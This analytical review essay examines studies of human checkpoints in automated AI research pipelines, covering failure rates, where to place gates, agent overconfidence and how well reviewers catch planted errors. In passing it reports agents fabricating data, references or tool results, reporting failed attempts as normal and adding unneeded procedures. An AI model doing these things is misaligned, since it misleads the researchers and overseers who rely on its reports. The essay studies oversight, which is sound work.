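*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested human checkpoints by running the same pipeline many times with and without them. The pipeline was HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), which Zhu and Wang had built at China Agricultural University. Without checkpoints, 72% of runs ended in a critical failure; with them, 16% did. But the version with checkpoints also had a second safeguard, and stopping a flawed project counted as a success, so the checkpoints alone probably reduced failures by much less than 56 percentage points.

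### The HLER experiment

HLER turns a dataset into an economics paper in 20 to 25 minutes, for about a dollar. It has three gates where a person steps in. At the first, they choose a research question from those the system proposes. At the second, they review the *identification strategy*, the argument that a comparison in the data will show cause and effect and not just a correlation. At the third, they decide whether the paper is credible enough to publish.

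The comparison version had no gates. It used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave the shared reasoning agents the same instructions. But it also let the model write its own code to prepare the data and calculate the results, while the gated version used fixed code that always gives the same output from the same input.

Each version ran 25 times on each of four datasets, for a total of 200 runs. The datasets were UK Biobank, which has health data on about 500,000 people; CHNS, a survey of households in China; CHARLS, a survey of people aged 45 and over in China; and CMGPD-Liaoning, a collection of population registers from Qing-dynasty China.

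Three experts in economics or quantitative social science judged every run, and the majority decided. Zhu and colleagues didn't tell them which version had produced each run, but the experts may sometimes have guessed, because only a gated run could end with a person refusing to publish.

| | No gates, model-written code | Gates and fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible with the available data | 37% | 83% |
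| Credible identification strategy | 31% | 65% |
| Text consistent with the results | 29% | 78% |
| Counted as a failure | 72% | 16% |

With human checkpoints, the failure rate fell most on the Qing-dynasty registers, from 88% to 16%, and least on CHARLS, from 64% to 20%. Zhu and colleagues had used a theoretical model of how to divide a researcher's attention to predict that oversight would help most with data unlike anything the language model had seen in training. The registers fit that description, since a PubMed search found two results for them and more than 18,000 for UK Biobank. But the support for the prediction is mainly that the version without checkpoints failed 22 times out of 25 on the registers and 16 times out of 25 on each of two other datasets, a difference that could be chance (p ≈ 0.10).

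The ungated version did worse than an earlier test would suggest. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) found that 87% of the questions the model proposed were feasible when it first received an audit and statistical profile of the dataset, compared with 41% when it received only the dataset's name and a broad description. According to the later paper, its two versions differed only in their gates and code, so the ungated one should also have had the audit. Yet only 37% of its runs were feasible. The experts may have applied a stricter standard in the later study, or the ungated version may have been weaker than the paper's description suggests.

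### When a stopped run counts as a success

In the gated version, 35% of runs missed the identification standard, but only 16% counted as failures, because Zhu and colleagues scored a run as a failure only if the paper it finally released had a critical flaw. If the person at a gate refused to approve a flawed project, the run counted as successful containment.

So at least 19 of the 100 gated runs had an identification problem but didn't count as failures, presumably because someone had stopped them. The paper doesn't report the number of stopped runs. The ungated version had nobody to stop a run, so every flawed run counted as a failure.

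Comparing identification scores is fairer. The share of runs that missed the identification standard fell by about half, from 69% to 35%, though this drop includes the effect of the fixed code.

Stopping bad papers also doesn't produce good ones. The ungated version produced 28 sound papers from 100 runs, and the gated version produced between 26 and 65. The maximum is 65 because 35 gated runs missed the identification standard. The total could be as low as 26 if different runs missed different standards, but it is closer to 65 if mostly the same runs missed all three, as happened in the ungated version.

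For someone reading HLER's papers, the share of released papers with a critical flaw matters more than the share of runs. If the gates stopped exactly 19 runs, 16 of the 81 released papers (20%) were flawed. If they stopped more, the share is higher. In either case, it is probably well below the ungated version's 72%.

The scoring rule also fails to penalize gates that are too strict. A person who rejected every project would have a failure rate of zero. Judging the gates properly would require knowing how many sound projects they stopped, which the paper doesn't report.

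One of the stopped projects is an example of containment. HLER proposed comparing rural and urban residents before and after China introduced a health insurance scheme for rural residents, to see whether the scheme had reduced inflammation. This comparison works only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand. The fixed code tested for this and found that the trends clearly differed.

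Early drafts understated the problem and suggested that analysing a smaller sample might fix it. The AI reviewers treated it as a reason not to publish only after several rounds of review, and the person at the last gate then refused publication. The project had already passed the gate designed to catch this kind of problem, where a person reviews the identification strategy. Nobody found a better comparison, so the question about inflammation remained unanswered.

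Another project partly corrected an error. It found that older people with urban employee insurance spent more on outpatient care, and early drafts claimed that the insurance caused the higher spending. But people often joined the scheme when they retired, and poor health can lead people to retire. After review inside the pipeline, later drafts described only an association and made weaker policy claims. The paper credits the review process for this change and doesn't mention a decision at a human gate.

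### Did the gates or the fixed code help more?

Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 projects, using CHNS and CHARLS, to measure the effects of gates and fixed code separately. They tested each of the four combinations (both safeguards, either one alone, or neither) 20 times. This kind of study, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, is called an *ablation*.

| | No gates | Gates |
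|---|---|---|
| Model-written code | 14 of 20 failed (70%) | 9 of 20 failed (45%) |
| Fixed code | 7 of 20 failed (35%) | 4 of 20 failed (20%) |

Gates lowered the failure rate by 25 percentage points with model-written code and by 15 with fixed code. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself (p ≈ 0.20 and 0.48 in Fisher's exact test). Overall, 13 of 40 gated runs failed, compared with 21 of 40 ungated runs. A Mantel–Haenszel test, which combines the two comparisons while keeping the two kinds of code separate, gives p ≈ 0.06, or 0.10 with a standard correction for small samples. This is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that gates help.

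The evidence for fixed code is stronger. Of the 40 runs with fixed code, 11 failed, compared with 23 of the 40 without it. The same test gives p ≈ 0.006, or 0.01 with the correction.

Some of the gates' apparent benefit may come from stopped runs being scored as successes. But in the two groups without gates, nobody could stop a run. Fixed code still halved the failures there, from 14 to 7, so it must have increased the number of sound papers.

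Zhu and colleagues found that removing one safeguard raised the failure rate by 15 points, removing the other raised it by 25, and removing both raised it by 50. Each safeguard therefore prevented fewer failures when the other was present. This suggests that the two caught some of the same problems, although Zhu and colleagues tentatively describe them as complementary. With so few runs, the pattern could also be chance.

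It isn't clear how the fixed code prevented so many failures. In the main experiment, the experts assigned each failed run one main cause, and they blamed data handling or code for only one of the 72 ungated failures and one of the 16 gated ones. Some coding mistakes may have led to problems that the experts classified differently, such as text that contradicted the results (18 ungated runs and 3 gated ones). Invented references and facts fell the most, from 21 ungated runs to 3 gated ones. It isn't obvious how fixed statistical code could prevent these, so the publication gate may have caused the drop.

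*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Keane, 2026) suggests why reviewing a plan may not be enough. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated a published analysis of eye treatment, so the right results were already known. In nine runs, the agent first wrote its own plan, and each time it chose a suitable statistical method. But seven of those runs left out 184 of the 5,978 eyes that belonged in the main analysis, apparently because the code mishandled cases exactly on a cut-off. The two best plans led to some of the worst code. One program crashed, and the other included a variable that its plan had excluded.

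In another nine runs, an investigator supplied the plan. Of the eight runs that finished, seven now included the right number of eyes. But the agent's code repeatedly included the variable that the plan excluded, and four of the eight runs got a main estimate wrong. A person at HLER's second gate could approve a good plan and still get a wrong result if the model wrote the code.

In the tutor study, HLER's first two gates would come before the model wrote the faulty line, and the third would come only after the model had finished the paper. Code that stayed the same in every run would avoid the problem if its author had treated blank marks correctly, but otherwise it would repeat the mistake each time.

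### Who operated the gates?

The HLER paper calls the person at the gates the "human PI" (principal investigator) but doesn't say who this was or whether several people shared the job. The main experiment and the ablation included 140 gated runs, with up to 420 decisions in total. If one of the system's developers made them, other users might do worse, because the developer knew the system's weaknesses and what the experiment was meant to show.

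In their methods section, Zhu and colleagues also mention "gate-specific approval agents" that ran only in the gated version, but they don't explain how these agents and the person divided the decisions. Part of the benefit they attribute to human oversight may therefore come from an extra check by a language model. They acknowledge that they didn't measure how long people spent at each gate, what those people looked at, or whether different people would have decided differently.

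Researchers using HLER may have improved papers without catching any mistakes, as may have happened in Agent Laboratory's co-pilot mode. In an example from the March 2026 version of HLER, the system proposed eight questions about rural women in China, seven of which were feasible, and the researcher chose one.

### Gates in economic theory

The same three researchers also tested gates in pAI-Econ-claude, their system for economic theory. Nine automatic gates use a language model to look for particular problems, such as an incomplete proof. These gates can recommend going back to an earlier stage, but only a person can order it. The person also reviews the work at six scheduled points.

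Zhu and colleagues gave the same five research requests to the gated system and to its language model alone. Two evaluators, a language model and a human economist acquainted with the authors, compared each pair of papers without knowing which was which. Both preferred the gated paper in the same four pairs and the other paper in the fifth. Coin flips would favor the gated system in at least four of five pairs 19% of the time.

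The average severity of problems, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 1.58 to 1.16. Overall usefulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.6 to 3.1. But the averages hide a large difference between the evaluators:

| | Direct request | Gated system |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of problems, language model's rating | 1.76 | 1.20 |
| Severity of problems, economist's rating | 1.40 | 1.12 |
| Usefulness, language model's rating | 2.0 | 3.0 |
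| Usefulness, economist's rating | 3.2 | 3.2 |

All of the improvement in average usefulness came from the language model's ratings. The economist found somewhat fewer problems in the gated papers but rated the two sets equally useful on average.

The gated system did best on a request about nutrition labels in the American candy market. Zhu and colleagues had deliberately described this market as a monopoly, although several companies compete in it. The model that received the request directly built its theory on that description. In the gated system, an automatic check flagged the false claim, and the researcher agreed to change the theory to one with two competing firms. A later check found a false claim about who benefits from simpler labels, and the system corrected that too.

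Both errors in the candy study were repaired, the first before anything depended on it. But a planted error shows only that the check can work, not how often ordinary requests contain an error of this kind.

The automatic checks seem to have found most of the problems, and the person decided what to do about them. In a study of drug procurement, the researcher approved the early checkpoints without substantial correction. The main claim changed only after an automatic proof check and a search for counterexamples showed it was too broad. In a study of food prices, a numerical check revealed that a calculation error had made subsidies seem better than cash transfers, which could have led the paper to recommend the wrong policy. After the correction, transfers did better in every case tested.

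The exception was a request to explain why children of similar ability receive different amounts of education in urban and rural China. The paper from the direct request covered school quality, family finances, barriers to migration and access to urban jobs. The gated system reduced these to a simpler theory, but its main claims still contained errors. The gated paper had more severe problems than the direct one (1.80 compared with 1.40) and was less useful (2.5 compared with 3.0). The gates had flagged some related risks but had not required a correction.

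Zhu and colleagues had themselves preferred the gated version of this paper before they knew which version was which, partly because it was more polished. This is a good reason to discount developers' ratings of papers written by their own systems.

The gated system also used between 4.6 and 18 times as much of the researchers' usage allowance as the direct request, and it received more expert help. The direct request might also have produced a better paper if an economist had spent the same time commenting on its drafts.

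### Corrections and approval

PaperClaw, a system from the University of Tokyo, can run autonomously or take human guidance at any stage. In *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Claude to compare an autonomous paper with a human-guided one. They report a tie at 7.0 out of 10, but their table gives the autonomous paper 6.5. The two papers scored the same for soundness and experimental rigour, while the guided one was clearer.

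Another autonomous run had stalled before it produced any results, and its draft scored only 3.0. Ye and colleagues conclude that people mainly help the weakest runs. That is plausible, but they don't report what happened when a person helped the stalled run. The papers were also on different topics, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of human guidance.

There is better evidence that people can rescue failing runs from data-to-paper, a 2024 system built by researchers at the Technion in Israel and a company called Epsio. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models to turn a dataset into a medical or social science paper. Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony (2024) ran it on tasks of varying difficulty and checked the papers for major errors:

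| Task | Wrong without human comments | Wrong with human comments |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and answer a question using simple data | 2 of 10 | Not tested |
| Analyse infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated health workers | 4 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Compare many ways to predict how deep to place a child's breathing tube | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

All four of the agent's unaided papers on infections failed because it had joined two files incorrectly or combined time periods in a way that distorted the data. About 15 short comments from a person were enough to produce a sound paper. On the breathing-tube task, the error rate without comments fell to between 10% and 20% when the agent had to compare fewer methods.

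The difference on the full breathing-tube task is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01), even with so few runs. But the developers both wrote the comments and judged the papers. Because they were trying to reproduce a published study, they also knew roughly what the right answer looked like, which a researcher with a new question wouldn't.

The preprint *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) reports that even in "autopilot" mode, a person approved every step, but without commenting. So the runs that failed nine times out of ten also stopped for human approval. In the successful runs, the person also gave the agent two or three one-sentence corrections, usually while it was writing code.

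This suggests that a checkpoint does little good unless the person uses it to find and correct mistakes. That fits the HLER results, in which gates before the coding stage seemed to help less than reliable code. Ifargan and colleagues add that the value of human comments depends strongly on expertise. Someone who didn't know how the infection files fitted together could easily have approved the wrong merge.

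## Where should checkpoints go, and how many are enough?

A researcher with time for only a few checkpoints has to choose which stages to check. One experiment compares several choices directly. System designers have also proposed rules, most of which nobody has tested with people at the checkpoints.

### Seven schedules on ten topics

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven schedules of human input in a 23-stage pipeline. Each schedule ran once on the same ten machine learning topics. An automatic judge scored the papers from 1 to 10, and a paper needed at least 5 to be accepted.

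| Schedule | Stages with input | Valid papers | Accepted, of 10 topics | Mean score, valid papers | Mean score, no paper counted as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | None | 8 | 2 | 4.03 | 3.42 |
| Three gates | 5, 9, 20 | 10 | 5 | 5.03 | 5.03 |
| Six targeted points | 5, 8, 9, 14, 17, 20 | 8 | 7 | 7.27 | 6.02 |
| Phase boundaries | 8 stages | 7 | 3 | 4.86 | 3.70 |
| Every stage | All 23 | 10 | 5 | 5.19 | 5.19 |
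| Early only | 5, 8, 9 | 8 | 3 | 4.28 | 3.62 |
| Late only | 14, 17, 20 | 6 | 3 | 5.08 | 3.45 |

The early stages in the table are literature screening (5), hypotheses (8) and experiment design (9). The late ones are analysis of the results (14), the paper draft (17) and a final quality check (20).

Liu and colleagues report acceptance rates of 87.5% for the six targeted points and 25% for full autonomy, but these rates exclude topics that ended without a valid paper. Over all ten topics, the rates are 70% and 20%. With so few topics, even that gap could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07 in Fisher's exact test). The six targeted points led to seven acceptances, compared with five each for three gates and a stop at every stage, which is very weak evidence that the targeted points work better (p ≈ 0.65).

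The average scores have the same problem. Among valid papers, the six-point schedule averages about two points higher than the every-stage schedule. If a missing paper counts as 1, the lowest score, the difference falls to 0.8 points.

The table also gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance. Of the 13 runs without a valid paper, 11 ended at stage 17, where the pipeline stops without drafting a paper if the experiments produced no usable measurements. Full autonomy failed on two topics and the late-only schedule failed on four. These two schedules are identical until stage 14, after the experiments have run, so the late help probably didn't cause the extra failures. If chance can change the outcome on two topics out of ten, it could also explain the gap between seven acceptances and five.

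### What early and late help can fix

Liu and colleagues conclude that early help makes projects feasible and late help keeps a paper's claims in line with its results. On one topic, the early input specified suitable statistical tests and cut an experiment from 240 combinations of settings to 60, which the pipeline had time to run. But a feasible experiment can still end in a paper with overstated claims, and the early-only schedule produced just three accepted papers.

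Late help can correct a paper's claims, but it can't supply measurements the experiments never produced. Liu and colleagues report that the schedule with only late help produced some of the strongest individual papers but the fewest valid ones.

This explanation makes sense, although the counts don't confirm it. Early help should have increased the number of valid papers, but the early-only schedule and full autonomy each produced eight. The best support is that, among the three schedules with three inputs each, the one covering both early and late stages had five acceptances, while early-only and late-only had three each.

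### Eight methods with identical results

Topic T10 shows what a well-aimed question can reveal. The pipeline had to compare kinds of cross-validation to find which works best for choosing a model when data are scarce. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will work on new data by repeatedly training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest.

Under full autonomy, the pipeline planned eight kinds, and all eight had exactly zero bias and zero variance, so the experiment couldn't show which was best. The paper passed the check for invented numbers because the zeros were real measurements from the logs. A separate check had flagged the identical results, but it could only issue a warning. The run continued, and the paper scored 4.

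In the six-point schedule, the system received instructions to make sure the methods gave different results and not to report measurements missing from the logs. The input also included a question about whether the slowest method would fit the time limit. This time the experiment found differences between nine procedures, and the paper scored 8.

Liu and colleagues credit the placement of the human input. But the input was a request for exactly the property that the other run lacked, and they don't say whether they wrote it before or after seeing that failure. The automatic check had also already found the problem. If its warning had paused the run, a person without prepared advice would have known where to look.

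### Did the stops help, or the advice?

The experiment used scripted expert input instead of live researchers, so it doesn't show what a person would notice at each stage. The schedules also differed in how much information they supplied. Under the every-stage schedule, the input at most of the 23 stops was just an approval, while the six-point schedule supplied specific advice.

Liu and colleagues say that every schedule received the same input at the stages it covered. If so, the every-stage schedule got all the advice from the six targeted points plus 17 other inputs, mostly approvals. It is hard to see why an approval would make a paper worse, so chance seems a likelier explanation for the every-stage schedule's lower scores than Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the approvals added "noise without information". If the every-stage schedule didn't get the same advice, the missing advice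 could explain the lower scores. Researchers could separate the effect of advice from the effect of stopping by pausing the pipeline at the same six stages in two sets of runs and giving advice in only one of them.

Even the number of interventions is uncertain. The text gives 19 for the six-point schedule and 29 for the every-stage schedule, but the table gives 6 and 23. Extra pauses triggered by the system's uncertainty may explain some of the gap for the six-point schedule.

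The grading may not have been independent either. In the T10 case, the scores came from the pipeline's own quality check at stage 20. That stage is also one of the six points where the pipeline received advice, so the advice may have affected the grading as well as the paper.

Running the pipeline several times is a cheaper alternative to human input. In another test on the same ten topics, Liu and colleagues ran it three times per topic without human input and kept the best paper for each. All ten topics then had a paper, but only three papers were accepted. Each run cost between $3 and $15, so repeated runs are a useful baseline for judging whether a checkpoint is worth a person's time.

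### Before decisions that are hard to undo

One common rule is to put people where a mistake would be hardest to reverse. Zhu and colleagues follow it in pAI-Econ-claude, their system for economic theory. At its strictest checkpoint, the researcher must choose an equilibrium concept, which defines what counts as a stable outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, for example, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Every later proposition and proof depends on the chosen concept, so changing it late means redoing most of the work. But a researcher can tone down an exaggerated interpretation at any time. All six regular checkpoints therefore come before the system interprets its results and writes the paper.

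The rule is sensible, but Zhu and colleagues tested it only as part of the whole system. Their clearest success, the candy market study, began with an automatic check that came before the strictest checkpoint.

*NORA* (2026) describes a research agent for spatial data that stops at nine points, partly so that it doesn't make irreversible decisions alone. It needs a person's approval before it downloads large files, replaces real data with synthetic data or submits the paper. The rule on synthetic data matters because The AI Scientist-v2 sometimes made up data without disclosing it. But the rule works only if the agent recognizes that it is about to replace real data and stops.

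Timing also affects what a person can judge fairly. In HLER, the person chooses the question and approves the method before seeing the final estimates. Zhu and colleagues compare this to preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan in advance so that they can't choose a method because they like its answer. But some problems become visible only in the results. Another review after the analysis can catch those, provided the person can't use it to quietly replace the original plan.

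Software engineers face a similar problem when an agent changes a live system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends putting human checkpoints where "intervention can still change the outcome". It also warns that if an agent keeps working while waiting for a decision, a rejection may arrive after other steps have used the rejected work.

### When the system is unsure

Fixed checkpoints can waste a person's time on routine work. AutoResearchClaw also has SmartPause, which estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and stops for a person when that estimate passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the person's past decisions, so SmartPause stops more often at stages where the person tends to overrule the system and less often where they nearly always approve.

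Liu and colleagues included SmartPause in the six-point schedule but never tested it separately. SmartPause could pause less and less often for a person who approves work without reading it, even at stages that need more attention.

A system like this also needs a measure of uncertainty that predicts failure early enough to be useful. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several measures on 646 difficult questions, most of which required long web searches. Five open-weight models attempted each question eight times and stated their confidence at every step.

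The researchers measured how well confidence separated successful runs from failed ones. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average score was 0.85 at the end of a run. Halfway through, no confidence measure scored above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

Early confidence was a poor guide partly because the agents often changed direction. In one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one change, and runs averaged 8.5 changes. An agent's low confidence in a search it later abandons is weak evidence about its final answer.

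Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their tests than intervening during the run. Restarting is reasonable for a search that costs a few dollars, but less attractive for a long experiment. It may also repeat the mistake if the cause is missing information. In the tutor study, a second run could easily delete the same blank rows.

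Agents can also be far too confident after they finish. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks:

| Model | Average predicted success after finishing | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Across all models and methods, 62% of predictions for tasks that failed put the chance of success at 70% or higher. A rule that paused work when the predicted chance was below 70% would therefore have missed most failures. Raising the threshold could help, but only if successful runs usually get higher predictions than failed ones. Gemini's estimates before starting averaged 99%, which leaves almost no room for a useful threshold. Asking the models to look for reasons the work might be wrong reduced the share of overconfident predictions about failures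 from 72% to 45%.

A threshold that suits one model may not suit its replacement. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models vary a lot in when they hand a decision to a person, and recommended measuring this for each model before using that model.

Some failures give an agent no reason to doubt itself. *Agon* lists 22 kinds of failure from its developers' research projects and classifies 10 as invisible to every agent in the system. In one robotics project, the robot never touched its target in 1,280 attempts, but every attempt was reported as completing normally. A person watching a video of a few attempts would probably have noticed straight away.

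### Where planted faults do the most harm

Another approach is to break each step on purpose and measure how much the final accuracy falls. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) first ran a workflow normally. They then altered one step, by changing its instructions, removing some of its context or replacing its output with a faulty one, and reran the later steps.

The tests covered more than 100 workflows for instruction following, mathematics and programming, with over 15,000 recorded runs. Faults in the last step did the most harm, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least, because later steps could often correct them. Steps that combined several inputs were more sensitive than others. Surprisingly, the number of later steps that used an output made little difference.

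Ro and colleagues therefore check the last step, then the first, and then the middle steps in order of how many inputs they combine. With the same checking budget, this order gave higher accuracy than random or evenly spaced checks. But the checkers were language models, and the main model had only 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to people reviewing research.

The method also measures only the damage a fault does once it occurs. A checkpoint's value depends as well on how often faults occur there and how likely the reviewer is to notice them. In the earlier ten-stage model, the final check helped much less when early faults were hard to see by that stage. Faults in the middle may also do more harm in a research pipeline, where later stages often receive only a summary of earlier work.

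These rules would put checkpoints in different places in the tutor study. A pause based on uncertainty probably wouldn't happen, because the coding agent may treat blank marks as missing data with high confidence. Ro and colleagues' rule would give the final paper and the original question priority over data cleaning. The rule about damaging mistakes could favor data cleaning, since all the later analysis uses the same file, but only if the designer realizes that this apparently routine step contains an important decision.

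### Should early reviews be closer together?

*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for reviewing more often at the start. In their model, an AI system produces work in stages without fully knowing what the person wants, and its average error grows with each stage since the last review. A review reduces the errors in the work so far, but takes more effort when there is more to read. Luo and Ding prove that, for a fixed number of reviews, the gaps between them should stay the same or get longer.

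For example, suppose a project has 11 stages and the error is 1 unit in the first stage after a review, 2 in the second, and so on. Each review halves the errors in the stages since the last one, but adds a penalty of half a unit for every stage completed so far. Three reviews then work best after stages 2, 5 and 9. If every review has the same penalty, evenly spaced reviews after stages 3, 6 and 9 are as good as any other schedule. In this model, reviews should be closer together early on because early reviews have smaller penalties.

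The model leaves out error cascades, because the expected error at a stage depends on the time since the last review, not on whether an earlier stage was wrong. Cascades could be another reason to review early, but the theorem doesn't establish this. Luo and Ding report that tests with literature reviews and web pages support their principle, but neither task involves running an experiment whose results later stages depend on.

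### A formula for dividing attention

HLER's developers asked a related question: how much effort should a person spend at one gate, and how much on overseeing the project as a whole? Zhu and colleagues give this formula for the share of effort to spend at the gate:

λ* = (1/ψA) ln(χ n ψA / ψZ)

- λ* is the best share of effort to spend at the gate, from 0 to 1. The rest goes to general oversight.
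- ψA is how productive effort is at the gate.
- ψZ is how productive effort is in general oversight.
- n is the number of candidate outputs the agent produces at that stage, such as research questions or drafts.
- χ describes how similar the candidates are in quality. A higher value means that they are closer together.

In the model behind the formula, general oversight improves the project, and effort spent at the gate reduces the burden of handling many candidates. That burden is χ n e^(−ψA λ), where λ is the share of effort spent at the gate, so each extra bit of gate effort helps less than the one before. The share is best when a little more effort would help equally whether spent on the gate or on general oversight.

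With ψA = 3, ψZ = 2, χ = 1 and n = 5 candidates, the person should spend ln(7.5)/3, or about 0.67, of their effort at the gate. This share falls to 0.14 with one candidate and rises to 0.90 with ten. With 14 or more candidates, the formula gives a value above 1, so all the effort should go to the gate.

The share is zero when χ n ψA is no greater than ψZ. If ψA in the example fell from 3 to 0.4, χ n ψA would be 2, the same as ψZ, and the gate would no longer be worth any effort. The model therefore allows full autonomy at stages where gates are unproductive or there are few candidates.

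These numbers are only an illustration. Zhu and colleagues chose the form of the model for simplicity and didn't estimate any of its quantities from their experiment, so HLER's lower failure rate doesn't show that the formula is right. The example is also at the edge of what the model allows, since average quality is finite only if χ is above 1. Setting χ to 1.5 raises the share to 0.81.

The formula also has some odd consequences. It assigns more effort to gates when candidates are similar in quality, because the model assumes that similar candidates are harder to manage. The best share doesn't depend on how unfamiliar the data are, even though gates prevent more failures in the model when the data are unfamiliar. The formula also treats each stage separately, so a researcher can't use it to divide an afternoon among three gates.

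### How often to stop

The right number of checkpoints seems to depend on how well a run is going. *Cadence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model inspected a coding agent's work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and gave advice. The researchers divided 300 programming tasks by whether the agent had solved them without advice. On the 155 it had failed, the agent succeeded 24% of the time with inspections every three steps and 14% with inspections every 15. On the 145 it had solved, it succeeded less often when inspections were more frequent.

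This is a problem for any fixed schedule, because nobody knows beforehand which runs will fail. The result shows that advice can harm work that was going well, but not how often a person should step in, because the inspector was also a model.

Checking every step can also cost a lot for little benefit. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 75.5% of tasks without checks. When an automatic checker chose among several possible actions at every step, the agent solved about 76%, at more than twice the cost.

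A few well-chosen checks can catch a good share of mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave AI reviewers drafts with planted errors and charged them for each line they looked up in the source. Reviewers who looked up one line caught a third of the errors. They chose the faulty line 32% of the time, about twice as often as chance would predict. Each further lookup caught additional errors, but fewer than the one before.

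How much human review a system needs also depends on how well it identifies its own doubtful cases. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, and the other needed 29.6%.

Extra stops take up time even when a person just approves the work. *Agon* describes a project that lost a night of computing because the system was waiting for a decision it didn't need. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), a study of AI research on chip design, reports that in 4 of 16 selected interventions in one project, people cut back on reviews or procedures that the agents themselves had added.

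Checkpoints are a greater burden when several agents need the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either keep searching for missing information or ask a person who also has to answer other agents. Whether the agent should ask depends on how many searches have failed, whether the person is free and what the other agents need. A checkpoint schedule that works for one project may therefore be too demanding for a researcher running four.

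Some checkpoints should become unnecessary over time. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes a system for materials science, separates corrections needed only once from decisions that come up in every project. After someone fixed a technical problem, the researchers saved the solution as a reusable instruction. People still had to set the goal, choose between major directions and decide when to stop. In the tutor study, someone should have to explain the blank marks only once, if the pipeline saves the explanation with the data. But people would have to decide in each new study whether to judge the tutor by pass rates or average marks.

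## How reliable is the person at the checkpoint?

A checkpoint stops a fault only if the person there notices it, knows what to do about it and is willing to hold up the run. Using several reviewers doesn't guarantee that the fault will be noticed. Gurram planted wrong details in agents' tool calls and had three people mark 100 of the resulting answers as correct or incorrect. All three agreed on 91 answers and split on the other nine. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.877, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

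For 85 of those answers, a program could recompute the right answer. It disagreed with the majority of the annotators on 18. When Gurram went through these 18, the recomputed answers supported the program in 16 cases and the annotators in none. The other two were unclear. In one, the agent had called an event "All Hands Meeting" instead of "All Hands".

The annotators judged answers against reference texts that described the task but didn't give the correct answer. A reference might be "Weather analysis for Mumbai", with no temperature. The annotators could see that an answer was about the weather in Mumbai, but not whether the agent had made it up. In eight of the 18 cases, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. In four others, it had rightly refused to do something, such as book a slot that was already taken, but the annotators marked it wrong because the references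 were written as if the action had gone ahead.

Three reviewers who read the same summary of a research project could all miss a problem that the summary leaves out. In the tutor study, all three could agree that the data looked clean without knowing about the 200 missing students.

### How many faults do people notice?

The experiment most like research review had only eight participants. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) used one of their research system's runs to generate a paper on predicting the effects of protein mutations, then planted errors in it that misrepresented the code or the logs. Each participant had up to an hour to find the errors. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the system's records and an "audit agent", an AI assistant that answers questions about those records.

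| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four people with only the paper and code together found one planted error. Some of their other 20 reports may have been real, unplanted problems. Some planted errors may also have contradicted only the logs, which this group didn't have. Even so, an hour with the paper and code is more than reviewers get at many checkpoints.

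*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with simpler work, gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing those tests didn't guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%), with rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

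In 34 of the 43 tasks where a defect survived review, the reviewers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a second reviewer should check the work.

Nor had they skipped checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each task:

| Stage reached | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
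| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more defects were fixed in other ways. The biggest loss is between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would.

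People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't. Fixing a defect takes time, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped on the other tasks. The tasks were easier than research in one important way, because participants had a complete list of requirements to check against.

Evidence from real experiments is rarer. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi et al., 2026) analyses the messages from three sessions in which one scientist directed a team of Claude agents at an X-ray facility. The scientist caught 12% of the specialist agents' corrected errors in each of the first two sessions and 26% in the third. The agent that made the error, or another agent, caught most of the rest. These figures exclude errors that nobody noticed, so the scientist's true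 detection rate was at most this high.

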